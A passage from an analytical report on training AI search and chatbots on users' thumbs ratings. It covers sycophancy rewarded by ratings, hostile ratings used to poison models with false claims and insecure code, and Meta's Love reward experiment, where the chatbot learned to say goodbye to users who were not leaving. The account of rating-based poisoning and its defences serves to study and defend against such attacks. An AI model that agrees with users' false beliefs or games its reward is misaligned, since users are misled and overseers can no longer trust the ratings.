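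The gap also varied with the user's attitude. When Chatbot Arena users were defensive or clearly wanted validation, it was +21.8 points for valid claims. When they invited criticism and were wrong, it was −3.5 points, a slight preference for the answer that challenged them.

People who press thumbs resemble Chatbot Arena's voters more than either group of paid raters, because they ask their own questions, have their own beliefs at stake and set their own standards. For a company that wants to know whether its thumbs ratings reward agreement, the warning from the +23.4 figure is therefore more relevant than the reassurance from the −2.3 figure.

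### From pairs to single thumbs

Thumbs ratings could reward agreement with mistaken beliefs more than votes between two answers do. Someone who sees one answer confirm a belief and another reject it learns that the belief is disputed and may reconsider it, but a single agreeable answer gives the user no reason to doubt. Thumbs ratings could also reward such agreement less, because a voter has to choose, and even a slight preference for agreement can decide the vote. A user who only slightly likes a single answer probably won't rate it.

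The advice experiments used single replies, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing two answers side by side. Naveed and Fain also gave each person just one assistant. In their main comparison, they randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of four versions of the same model and had them discuss policies with it, such as a four-day working week. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. Another 198 people each used one of the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written.

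The accurate version got significantly lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three, but the sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users 72% of the time on a benchmark of stated opinions, so extra agreement may have had little room to raise ratings. The result fits the Chatbot Arena figures on wrongful pushback, and suggests that users may lower their ratings for contradiction more than they raise them for extra flattery. But each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from flattery. The policy questions also had no right answer, so the ratings can't show how users respond when they are wrong.

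These studies make it likely that thumbs ratings favor agreement, as votes do, but they don't give a number that a company could use to correct its thumbs-up share. A half-point difference on a seven-point scale could mean many more thumbs-up or hardly any more, depending on how many users were close to pressing the button. Even a small bias can matter once a company trains on the ratings, as OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests.

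### From personal advice to search

The effect is probably weaker for most searches than for personal advice. Many searches express no belief, and when they do, the user may not care about it. Someone who asks why a shop closed in 2019 loses nothing by learning that it closed in 2021, but being told that you treated your sister badly is much less pleasant. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that sycophancy about personal matters carries risks that sycophancy about factual questions doesn't. Users can also check a date, but they can't look up whether they treated a sister badly.

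People can become attached to factual claims, even dry ones. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a chatbot told a participant who was trying to fix a machine-learning model that the problem was overfitting, meaning the model had learned its training examples too closely. The participant didn't believe it and later rated the chatbot as unreliable for that reason. The researchers present this as a case of relying too little on the chatbot. In search, such attachment probably affects ratings most for questions about politics, health and expensive purchases the user has already made.

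For example, if the system's narrower searches for the question about vaccines and autism keep the false premise, such as "how vaccines trigger autism", they may return pages that promote it and give the model material for an answer about competing theories. Searches for evidence on whether there is any link would make a correction easier to write.

Suppose 10,000 people ask the question. Of these, 3,000 believe that vaccines cause autism, while 7,000 have only heard the claim and want to know more. A company compares the "still debated" answer with the correct one. These invented rates describe how each group would respond:

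| | Thumbs-up from believers | Thumbs-down from believers | Thumbs-up from others | Thumbs-down from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Still debated" | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Correct answer | 0% | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |

The "still debated" answer gets 130 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, so 57% of its ratings are positive. The correct answer gets 140 thumbs-up and 185 thumbs-down, or 43% positive. The correct answer scores lower even though the larger group prefers it, because believers who dislike being corrected rate far more often than anyone else. Part of the apparent reward for agreement is therefore selection bias.

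If only 1,000 of the 10,000 people were believers, the same rates would give the "still debated" answer 52% and the correct one 65%. The company has no record of who believed what. Someone who types "explain the mechanism" may believe the premise or may just be repeating a headline. A reviewer who knows the premise is false can pick the better answer without knowing how many people believed it.

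## Turning ratings into training data

No company can have a knowledgeable reviewer check every rating, so a company that wants to train on ratings has to clean them in bulk, turn each one into a label, fit a model to the labels and check what the model has learned. In AI search, it also has to decide which part of the system each label applies to.

### Removing unreliable raters

In August 2022, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, who could rate any of its messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used 94,428 of these ratings to build a reward model for the chatbot's successor, BlenderBot 3x.

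Users rated about 4.5% of the bot's messages, which is a high rate, and gave about as many likes as dislikes. To check how reliable the ratings were, the researchers had three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and took the majority view. The crowdworkers considered 90% of the liked messages good, compared with 83% of the unrated ones. But they also considered many disliked messages good, from 38% of those that users had marked as off topic to 71% of those marked "other". The average for disliked messages, weighted by how often users picked each reason, is about 49%.

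If the crowdworkers were right, half of the "bad" labels in the raw data were wrong. The crowdworkers presumably made some mistakes, since only the users knew what they wanted. But some users weren't trying to help. An automatic classifier flagged about 30% of participants as having adversarial or toxic conversations with the bot.

The researchers cleaned the data with "user-based denoising", which works as follows:

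1. Split the ratings into several parts. Train a model on all parts but one and have it predict the ratings in the part left out. Repeat this until every rating has a prediction from a model that never saw it.
2. For each user, calculate the share of ratings that disagree with the predictions.
3. If that share is above a chosen threshold, delete all of the user's ratings.

For example, if the predictions disagree with seven of someone's ten ratings and the threshold is 50%, all ten go.

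Cleaning the data raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2%. The comparison favours the crowdworkers somewhat, because the researchers measured accuracy on messages that three annotators had all labelled the same way. Still, the crowdworkers' labels produced a much more accurate model with a quarter of the data, and cleaning closed only a small part of the gap.

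The method has two weaknesses that would matter in AI search. First, many people probably rate only once, so their share in step 2 is either 0% or 100%, and the method deletes their rating whenever it differs from the model's prediction. Second, the method treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of unreliability. If most users like an answer that recommends the wrong weedkiller, the model will predict a thumbs-up, and the method will treat a thumbs-down from a gardener who knows better as unreliable.

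*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proposes a gentler method that learns a trust weight for each rater along with the reward. If someone's ratings look random, their weight moves towards zero. If their ratings are consistently the opposite of what the model predicts, the weight becomes negative, and training counts their thumbs-down as a thumbs-up. This works only if reliable raters outnumber hostile ones. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that when hostile raters are the majority on some kinds of question, no way of combining the ratings is enough, and the system needs outside checks. Honest but mistaken raters can cause the same problem. In the vaccine example, 185 of the 325 people who rated the correct answer pressed thumbs-down, so a cleaning method that trusts the majority would remove the people who rated it correctly.

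*Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) suggests testing raters by showing them an uninformative but true answer next to a false one, then giving priority in training to ratings from those who pick the true one. It also notes that testing people without telling them raises a consent problem.

### Ratings meant to plant false content

Some people may rate answers to make a model repeat something false, such as a claim about a company's shares. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much someone could influence a model this way with an ordinary account, which lets them write prompts and rate answers but not edit the answers or the training data.

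The experiments used small open models with about seven billion parameters. In one test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile ratings that promoted a false claim about an animal that doesn't exist. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards.

The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. When the researchers mixed 100 hostile ratings about invented financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. They suggest this happens because the hostile ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract the shift.

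The effects were much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 2,000 examples, the false claims about the animal and the financial news didn't carry over. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile ratings out of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. The exception was programming, where a model trained on 2,000 examples, 10% of them hostile, wrote code with a known security flaw in 60% of its solutions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

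AI search may be harder to influence in this way, because the language model writes from pages the system has just retrieved. But if the company also trains its ranking on ratings, hostile ratings could promote bad pages.

Since honest ratings don't dilute hostile ones very well, a company can limit how many ratings from one account enter a training run. With a limit of five, 100 hostile ratings would require at least 20 accounts. Honest users would lose little, because few of them rate that often.

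The company can also keep a held-out set of questions with known answers and compare the model's answers before and after training. The questions need to cover the subjects people have been rating, especially any with a sudden burst of thumbs-up for one claim. A general knowledge test isn't enough, because the models' scores on one barely changed in these experiments. The set should include requests for code and open-ended answers as well as multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues leave defences to future research, so it isn't clear how much protection either measure gives.

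### Deciding what counts as a bad example

After cleaning the ratings, the company has to decide what to do with the answers that nobody rated. It can leave them out and label each thumbs-up 1 and each thumbs-down 0. In the earlier example with 100,000 answers, the training data would then contain 800 ones and 1,200 zeros, and a well-fitted model's predictions would average 0.40. Or it can label every answer without a thumbs-up 0, and the predictions would average 0.008. The first model estimates how likely a rated answer is to have a thumbs-up, and the second estimates how likely any answer is to get one. Neither estimates quality, since 80% of the answers were good and both averages are far lower.

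Meta used the second scheme for its Love reward model, with hearts in place of thumbs. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with users returning. Among new users, a rate of giving hearts on the first day that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and a user who returns hasn't necessarily received correct answers.

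Since only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart, about 999 of every 1,000 labels would be 0. Almost all of these zeros mean that the user didn't react. A correct tax answer that someone read and used without reacting would get the same label as a useless one.

Hearts are so rare that training on a random sample would also be inefficient, since one million messages would contain about 1,000 of them. Meta instead built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts, a step known as upsampling. Each example contained up to ten turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and the label.

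### Fitting the reward model

Han and colleagues started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single probability. They trained it with a standard loss for yes-or-no labels, binary cross-entropy:

L = −(1/N) × Σ [ y_i × log(p_i) + (1 − y_i) × log(1 − p_i) ]

L is the loss, which training minimizes, N is the number of examples, and log is the natural logarithm. Σ sums the terms over all examples. For the i-th example, y_i is 1 if the response got a heart and 0 if it didn't, and p_i is the model's predicted probability of a heart.

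For each example, only one of the two terms inside the brackets is nonzero. If the response got a heart, the loss is −log(p_i). A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Over many similar examples, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the share of them that have hearts in the training data.

Upsampling makes that share much higher in the training data than in real use. Suppose the training data for a certain kind of response contain 100 examples with hearts and 100 without. The model learns to predict a 50% chance of a heart. But Meta's sampling raised the ratio of responses with hearts to responses without them to about 111 times its level in ordinary traffic. The 100 examples without hearts represent about 11,100 real responses, so the real chance of a heart is 100 / 11,200, or about 0.9%.

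In general, the company can convert a score s into a real probability p by correcting the odds:

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × (0.001 / 0.999) / (0.10 / 0.90)

The last two fractions in the formula are the odds of a heart in ordinary traffic and in the training data. The formula assumes that the model fits the training data well and that the sampling changed only the proportion of hearts.

| Score from the reward model | Real chance of a heart |
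|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.9% |
| 0.90 | 7.5% |
| 0.99 | 47% |

By Meta's own figures, responses from its baseline chatbot had an average score of 0.022, about 22 times the real rate of heart reactions, which was 0.1%. Converting that average with the formula gives only 0.02%, which is too low, so the company has to convert each score first and then take the average.

The inflation doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, so it is harmless if the company only wants a ranking. But it matters if someone reads a score of 0.5 as "half of users would love this". It also matters when a company adds the score to other rewards, because a difference of 0.4 between two scores may correspond to a difference of less than one percentage point in the actual rate of hearts.

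### Training on thumbs without a reward model

A company can also skip the reward model and train the language model on the rated answers directly. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. It needs only single answers with a good or bad label, which makes it a natural fit for thumbs. Hillel and colleagues, who used it in most of their experiments, give its loss as

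L(θ) = E [ 1 − σ( f × β × ( r − z ) ) ]

r = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

z = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and E for the average over all the rated examples.
- x is the question with its context, and y is the answer that the user rated.
- f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training would write answer y to question x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a copy from before this training that stays fixed.
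- r shows how much more or less likely the answer has become. It is 0 if nothing has changed, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
- z, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of r over the answers that the model in training would now write. The dot stands for all possible answers. It measures how far the model has drifted from the reference model on this question.
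- β is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss responds to a given change.
- σ is the function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so r and z are both 0 and every example has a loss of 0.5. Suppose training then makes an answer twice as likely, so r = log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1 and z still close to 0, the loss falls to 0.33 if the answer had a thumbs-up and rises to 0.67 if it had a thumbs-down. Training to reduce the loss therefore makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. Because z is subtracted from r, a liked answer's loss falls below 0.5 only if the answer has gained more than the model's general drift.

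KTO reproduces labeling mistakes more directly than a reward model does. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a cake recipe without flour, training makes that recipe more likely. A reward model trained on thousands of other recipes could learn that this one is unusual.

Meta's work on BlenderBot 3x supports using a reward model, although it tested a different loss from KTO. Xu, Ju and colleagues trained one version of a smaller BlenderBot directly on users' thumbs ratings. They trained a second version on labels from a reward model, which had been trained on the same ratings and labelled all of the bot's messages, including unrated ones. The researchers' main reward model, which was also trained on crowdworkers' labels, classed 83.3% of the original model's replies as good, compared with 85.1% for the first version and 89.5% for the second. These scores may be biased towards the second version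 because they also came from a reward model. But the second version also scored highest on overlap with expert-written replies (16.8, against 15.2 for the first version and 16.5 for the original model).

### Checking the reward model

In a test on 5,000 conversations from after the period its training data covered, the Love reward model scored responses with hearts above those without 85% of the time. Han and colleagues report this as an AUROC of 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5. Unlike plain accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on how rare hearts are. A model that always predicted "no heart" would be 99.9% accurate on ordinary traffic but would never identify a response that got one.

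But a model can get a high AUROC from the topic alone, as with the recipes and parking fines. If friendly chats make up 20% of traffic and receive 80% of the hearts, a model that scores every friendly chat high and everything else low gets an AUROC of about 0.80. The real model may have learned much more than this, but we can't tell from its AUROC of 0.85.

The researchers also checked whether the score went up with length. The correlation was 0.10, so length accounts for only about 1% of the variation in scores. This is reassuring because votes in Search Arena favoured longer answers, and training tends to exaggerate such a preference.

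Han and colleagues ran a separate test of how much accuracy a reward model loses by learning from single ratings instead of pairs. They used public data from Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the better of two responses to each prompt. They trained one reward model on the full pairs. For another, they kept a random response from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had picked it and 0 if not. The second model was about 3% less accurate at picking the better response in new pairs. The gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

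This result is encouraging only about the format of thumbs ratings. The researchers kept responses at random, so every prompt was equally likely to end up with a 1 or a 0, and its topic couldn't help the model predict the rating. Annotators didn't choose which responses to rate, and each had seen an alternative. Thumbs ratings from real users have none of these advantages, so the loss from using them is probably larger than 3%.

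A more demanding check would take pairs of answers to the same question from the company's own traffic and have annotators look up the facts to judge which answer is better. If the reward model has a high AUROC on ratings but picks the better answer in only 55% of these pairs, it has mostly learned which questions tend to get a thumbs up, whatever the answer.

### Which part of the search to change

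In AI search, a company has to find out what caused a thumbs-down before training on it. Otherwise, it may change the language model when the problem was in the search or the ranking.

An experiment at the chip company NVIDIA shows how hard it is to trace the cause. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) studies an internal assistant that answers employees' questions from company documents. The assistant sends each question to one of seven specialised components, then rephrases it, retrieves and ranks documents, and writes an answer with citations. For every answer, the system logs the chosen component, the rephrased question, the retrieved documents and the prompts, which is close to the full record a company would want.

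In three months, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. The researchers traced 26 of the thumbs-down (5.25%) to questions being sent to the wrong component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. They estimated from a review of 250 cases that bad rephrasing caused another 3.2%. They labeled the remaining 91.5% "other", which could include bad retrieval, bad ranking, invented facts and complaints that weren't the system's fault.

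A language model helped search for routing errors. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real errors. The paper reports a 77% success rate, but 32 out of 140 is 23%, and 77% appears to be the share of false alarms.

Very few ratings ended up as training data for a particular component. For rephrasing, the researchers picked four real failures and had a large language model generate 5,000 similar examples. A smaller model trained on these was 77.5% accurate on examples from the same synthetic set, compared with 73.8% for the old model. The new routing model was as accurate as the old one (96%) and about three times as fast. These improvements are useful, but they came mostly from synthetic data and a smaller model, and the researchers don't report whether employees gave fewer thumbs-down afterwards.

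If a company stores a full record, it can narrow down the cause of a failure by repeating the search with one part changed. For the lawn question, an engineer could give the language model a page known to be correct. If the answer is still wrong, the writing is at fault. If it is now right, the engineer can check whether the search ranked the correct page too low or never found it. A person or a program has to identify the correct page each time, so this method suits a sample of failures better than millions of them.

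### Asking about each stage

Users could also say what went wrong. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) tested this with chatbots that search the internet. Paid crowdworkers chose a task, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas, and talked with a bot about it. After every reply, they said whether it was satisfactory and whether the bot needed a better search query, better use of the search results or some other improvement. They then wrote a better query, selected the relevant part of the results or wrote a better reply.

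In the training data from the first round, the crowdworkers found fault with 48% of replies. Of these, 28% needed a better query, 37% needed better use of the results and 35% had some other problem. A company that collected only thumbs ratings would have had the same "bad" label for all three groups.

The researchers trained several versions of two bots on different kinds of feedback, and crowdworkers then judged the replies. SeeKeR writes a search query, picks out the useful information and then writes a reply, all as separate steps. BlenderBot 2 has a separate query writer but handles the other two steps together. The table shows the share of good replies:

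| Feedback used in training | SeeKeR | BlenderBot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 33.2% |
| Corrected final replies | 52.2% | 40.3% |
| Good or bad ratings only | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Corrections to each component | 56.7% | 42.0% |
| Corrections to each component, plus ratings | 59.1% | 47.0% |

Component-level feedback worked better than corrected final replies for both bots. With SeeKeR, it cut the share of replies that needed a better search query from 11.9% to 8.6%, while training on corrected final replies cut it only to 11.1%.

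Simple ratings, however, did surprisingly well. For SeeKeR, they came within 1.2 points of the component-level corrections, even though giving a rating takes one press rather than a written query. The researchers used the ratings to train a classifier that steers the bot away from bad replies word by word, so the result depends on the method as well as the feedback. Combining the two kinds of feedback worked best for both bots, which suggests that they contain different information.

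The crowdworkers had to give feedback after every reply, and the researchers warn that asking ordinary users for this much detail might put them off using the system.

In their NExT-Search proposal, Dai and colleagues try to solve this with two modes. In User Debug Mode, users can see and correct the stages of a search. Someone planning a trip to a conference could delete a search for sightseeing, add one for registration fees, move the official website above a news article and correct the dates in the answer. The system would then repeat the later stages and save each correction as training data for the relevant component, for example by treating the original searches as bad examples and the edited ones as good.

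Shadow User Mode is for people who don't want to do this. A software agent learns a user's preferences from past searches and suggests corrections at each stage, so the user only has to confirm them. The researchers hope the agent will need less confirmation over time. They also imagine a "feedback store" where experienced users could sell their corrections as templates.

NExT-Search is a proposal, and the paper reports no trials of either mode. I think User Debug Mode is more promising because its corrections come from people who looked at the evidence. An agent that imitates a user may also imitate the user's mistakes. If someone believes vaccines cause autism, the agent might rank pages that promote the idea higher, and the system would record this as feedback. The store could increase participation, but paying for corrections would also give people a reason to submit bad ones.

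### Replacing users' ratings

No AI search company seems to have published a detailed account of training its system directly on thumbs from real users. The most relevant recent paper, *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), describes how the Chinese search company Baidu improves its AI search without them, using language models to simulate user feedback. Zhong and colleagues consider real feedback too sparse, too late and too hard to trace to a cause.

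The simulator first splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each one. It then scores the answer on whether it meets the user's need, whether its facts are correct and, for questions that need several perspectives, whether it covers them. If the answer fails, the simulator searches for what is missing and has the system write a new version. If the answer passes, a model grades each source page from 0 to 4 for how much it contributed. The model repeats the grading several times with the pages in different orders to make the grades more stable. The grades are training data for retrieval and for choosing what the language model reads.

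Baidu compared this with its older method of learning from clicks on individual pages. The share of answers that passed an automatic evaluation rose by 4.2 percentage points. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the new answers more often than the old ones, by a margin of 4.8% of all comparisons. The "answer-level feedback" in the paper's results means judgements by models, not ratings by users.

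The simulator avoids several problems with thumbs ratings. It can judge any answer, it looks for evidence before judging, and it doesn't mark answers down for containing bad news. But it can only infer the user's need from the question, so it won't account for the gardener's dog. If the web pages it finds are wrong, it may also approve the search system's error.

Other methods avoid the problem of blame by changing what people or models judge. *Lean Finder* (2025), a search engine for mathematical theorems, learned from 1,154 preferences, some from users and some from GPT-4o. These preferences are about the search results, so it is clear which component to train. *BRIDGE* (2026) divides the credit for an answer among the retrieved passages by measuring how likely each passage makes the correct answer. This requires a reference answer for every question, which a thumbs rating doesn't supply.

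A company may be able to fix a single error without retraining the language model. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (2026) describes a system that turns users' feedback into factual corrections and style guidelines, saves them with the question, and looks them up when someone asks a similar question. If the gardener comments that the product kills grass, the next person who asks about weeds could get a better answer. The company would have to verify the comment first, because a false correction would spread just as quickly.

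## What happens when a model is optimised for ratings

A reward model only scores answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, which can turn a slight preference in the ratings into a large change in behaviour.

### How a small preference grows

Companies usually train with a penalty for drift, because a reward model is only reliable for answers like those it learned from. For each question, training looks for the model π with the highest value of

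average reward − c × KL(π ‖ π_0)

Here π_0 is the model before training, and c sets how much drift costs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the KTO formula, the average of log(π(y) / π_0(y)) over the answers y that the new model writes. Written out in full, with r(y) for the reward of answer y, the expression is

Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − c × log( π(y) / π_0(y) ) ]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't gain anything. This is true only if the part in square brackets is the same for every answer, and solving for π(y) then gives

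π(y) = π_0(y) × e^(r(y)/c) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies an answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now take questions in which the user states a false belief. Suppose 20% of the model's answers to them are sycophantic, and each of these earns d more reward than an answer that corrects the user. Z cancels when we compare the two groups:

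odds of a sycophantic answer after training = odds before × e^(d/c)

The odds before training are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

| Reward advantage in units of the penalty (d/c) | Odds after training | Sycophantic share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.85 | 65% |
| 3 | 5.02 | 83% |

The shift depends only on the ratio d/c, so even a weak preference can cause a large shift if the penalty on drift is small. In HH-RLHF, when only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, that answer won 58% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward advantage of d = 0.32. That advantage would raise the sycophantic share from 20% to 26% with c = 1, and to 86% with c = 0.1.

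These figures are for a model that is flexible enough to reach the optimum and is trained until it does. Real training usually stops earlier, so the change is often smaller.

### When training increases sycophancy

Real sycophantic answers don't all have the same advantage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the condition for the general case. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) On a question with a false belief, training increases sycophancy exactly when

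average of e^(r/c) over agreeing answers > average of e^(r/c) over correcting answers

Both averages are over answers from the model before training. If c is large, the condition is essentially that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If c is small, a few answers with very high scores can determine the result.

For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy flattery and score −1, but one in ten is persuasive and scores 4. Agreeing answers then average −0.5, so a team that looked only at average scores would expect sycophancy to fall. With c = 10, it falls from 20% to 19.4%. With c = 1, it rises to 59%, because training multiplies the odds of persuasive flattery relative to a correction by about 55.

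The share of answers that agree with the user before training also matters. If it is 0.1%, even an advantage of 3 raises it only to 2%, so a model that already corrects a misconception reliably will probably keep correcting it.

The reward advantage has to come from the people who judged the answers, since optimisation can't create it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because that person may share the misconception. They didn't test this, but it is worrying for thumbs ratings, which companies always collect from the person who asked.

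Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions with an added cue suggesting a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest.

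The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max( 0, c × log( M_agree / M_correct ) )

M_agree and M_correct are the two averages in the condition above. When all sycophantic answers have the same advantage d, λ equals d and the share of sycophantic answers stays at 20%. In the example with persuasive flattery and c = 1, λ is about 1.76. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest effective correction, meaning that among all models no more sycophantic than the original, it produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training.

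The correction stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove what was there before. It also needs a detector that can identify when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. This can be hard. For example, a detector might classify the "still debated" answer about vaccines as neutral, and training would then make such answers more common. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler agreement penalty reduced sycophancy.

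A penalty can also be too strong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing users' influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops updating when it should. If the gardener correctly points out that the label forbids use on lawns, the model should change its answer.

### How much of the problem comes from preferences

A model may be sycophantic before this training begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at each stage of their development. The tests measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice.

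Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In every comparison, the model had already reached at least 92% of its later score after learning to imitate example answers. On the opinion test, OLMo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

This is good evidence that preferences don't cause all sycophancy. It is less informative about live thumbs ratings, because these models learned from published data sets. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some of the sycophancy may have come from them. The results also fit the condition above, under which training can increase or decrease sycophancy.

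Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the growth directly, using LLM judges in place of people. They trained copies of a small Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 steps, the copies trained for the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 points more often than those trained for its opposite. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions, so the size of the effect isn't typical. The judges weren't told to reward sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness, which Claude wrote, rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the model learned to give such answers.

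### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta has tried optimising for reactions from real users. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the Love reward model, which predicts heart reactions. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for drift. Users then received one of the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

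| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula can convert the drop into a rough preference rate. A drop of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. Users gave the aggressive version more hearts even though annotators would probably have found its answers slightly worse.

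The most visible change was in tone. The answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Some answers from the aggressive version were plainly broken. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more. In another response that the Love model scored highly, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a wonderful day.

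The reward model had learned a real pattern, since messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. But in those conversations the user had usually already decided to leave, and the farewell was a polite reply. Training then made the model say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. This is reward hacking, because the score rises without the answer improving.

Few of the extra hearts probably came from the farewells. At the baseline rate of 0.1%, a million answers get about 1,000 hearts, so a 28% increase adds 280. The aggressive version also wrote about 21,000 more answers with "bye" per million. If each was still twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have added only about 21. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone. Optimisation can therefore make a bad habit much more common even when the habit does little to raise ratings.

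### Why CharacterFlywheel stopped rewarding thumbs directly

Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters, ran into a similar problem with a different reward. They describe 15 versions of their model. The main reward model was trained on annotators' choices, and models that predicted users' reactions supplemented it.

The team tracked a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scored a new version's answer higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations with users, which looked like the best result so far. On internal conversations, however, it did worse than the previous version, with a win rate of 43.7%.

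In a seven-day A/B test, version 12 had almost no effect on how regularly people used the characters (+0.05%), and those who used them did so 2.9% less. Version 11 had raised the same two measures by 4.5% and 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had moved into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable. Version 12's emoji use had also risen sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two win rates, as a warning, and aims for about 60%. Versions 13 to 15 improved engagement again.

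Version 12 shows that even carefully collected judgements stop being a good guide when a model is optimised too strongly for them. Its main reward came from annotators' choices, so it doesn't show that thumbs ratings are worse than those choices. The team had even less reason to trust the models trained on reactions, which had four known biases, so after version 12 it used their predictions only to help choose training examples.

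This method, called rejection sampling, works as follows:

1. Take a prompt from a real conversation and have a model write several answers.
2. Score the answers with the main reward model, with the predicted chance of a thumbs-up or a continued conversation as additional scores.
3. Keep the best answer if its score is above a threshold, and train the next version to imitate it.

Selection is a weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning because it can only pick from answers that a model has already written, and it happens once per version instead of at every step. Suppose 20% of answers are sycophantic and the scoring always ranks them first. With four candidates per prompt, the chance that at least one is sycophantic is 1 − 0.8^4, so 59% of the selected answers would be sycophantic. If the next version gave sycophantic answers at exactly that rate, a second round of selection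 would raise the share to 97%. Sycophantic answers are much less likely to rank first every time if thumbs are a minor score among several.

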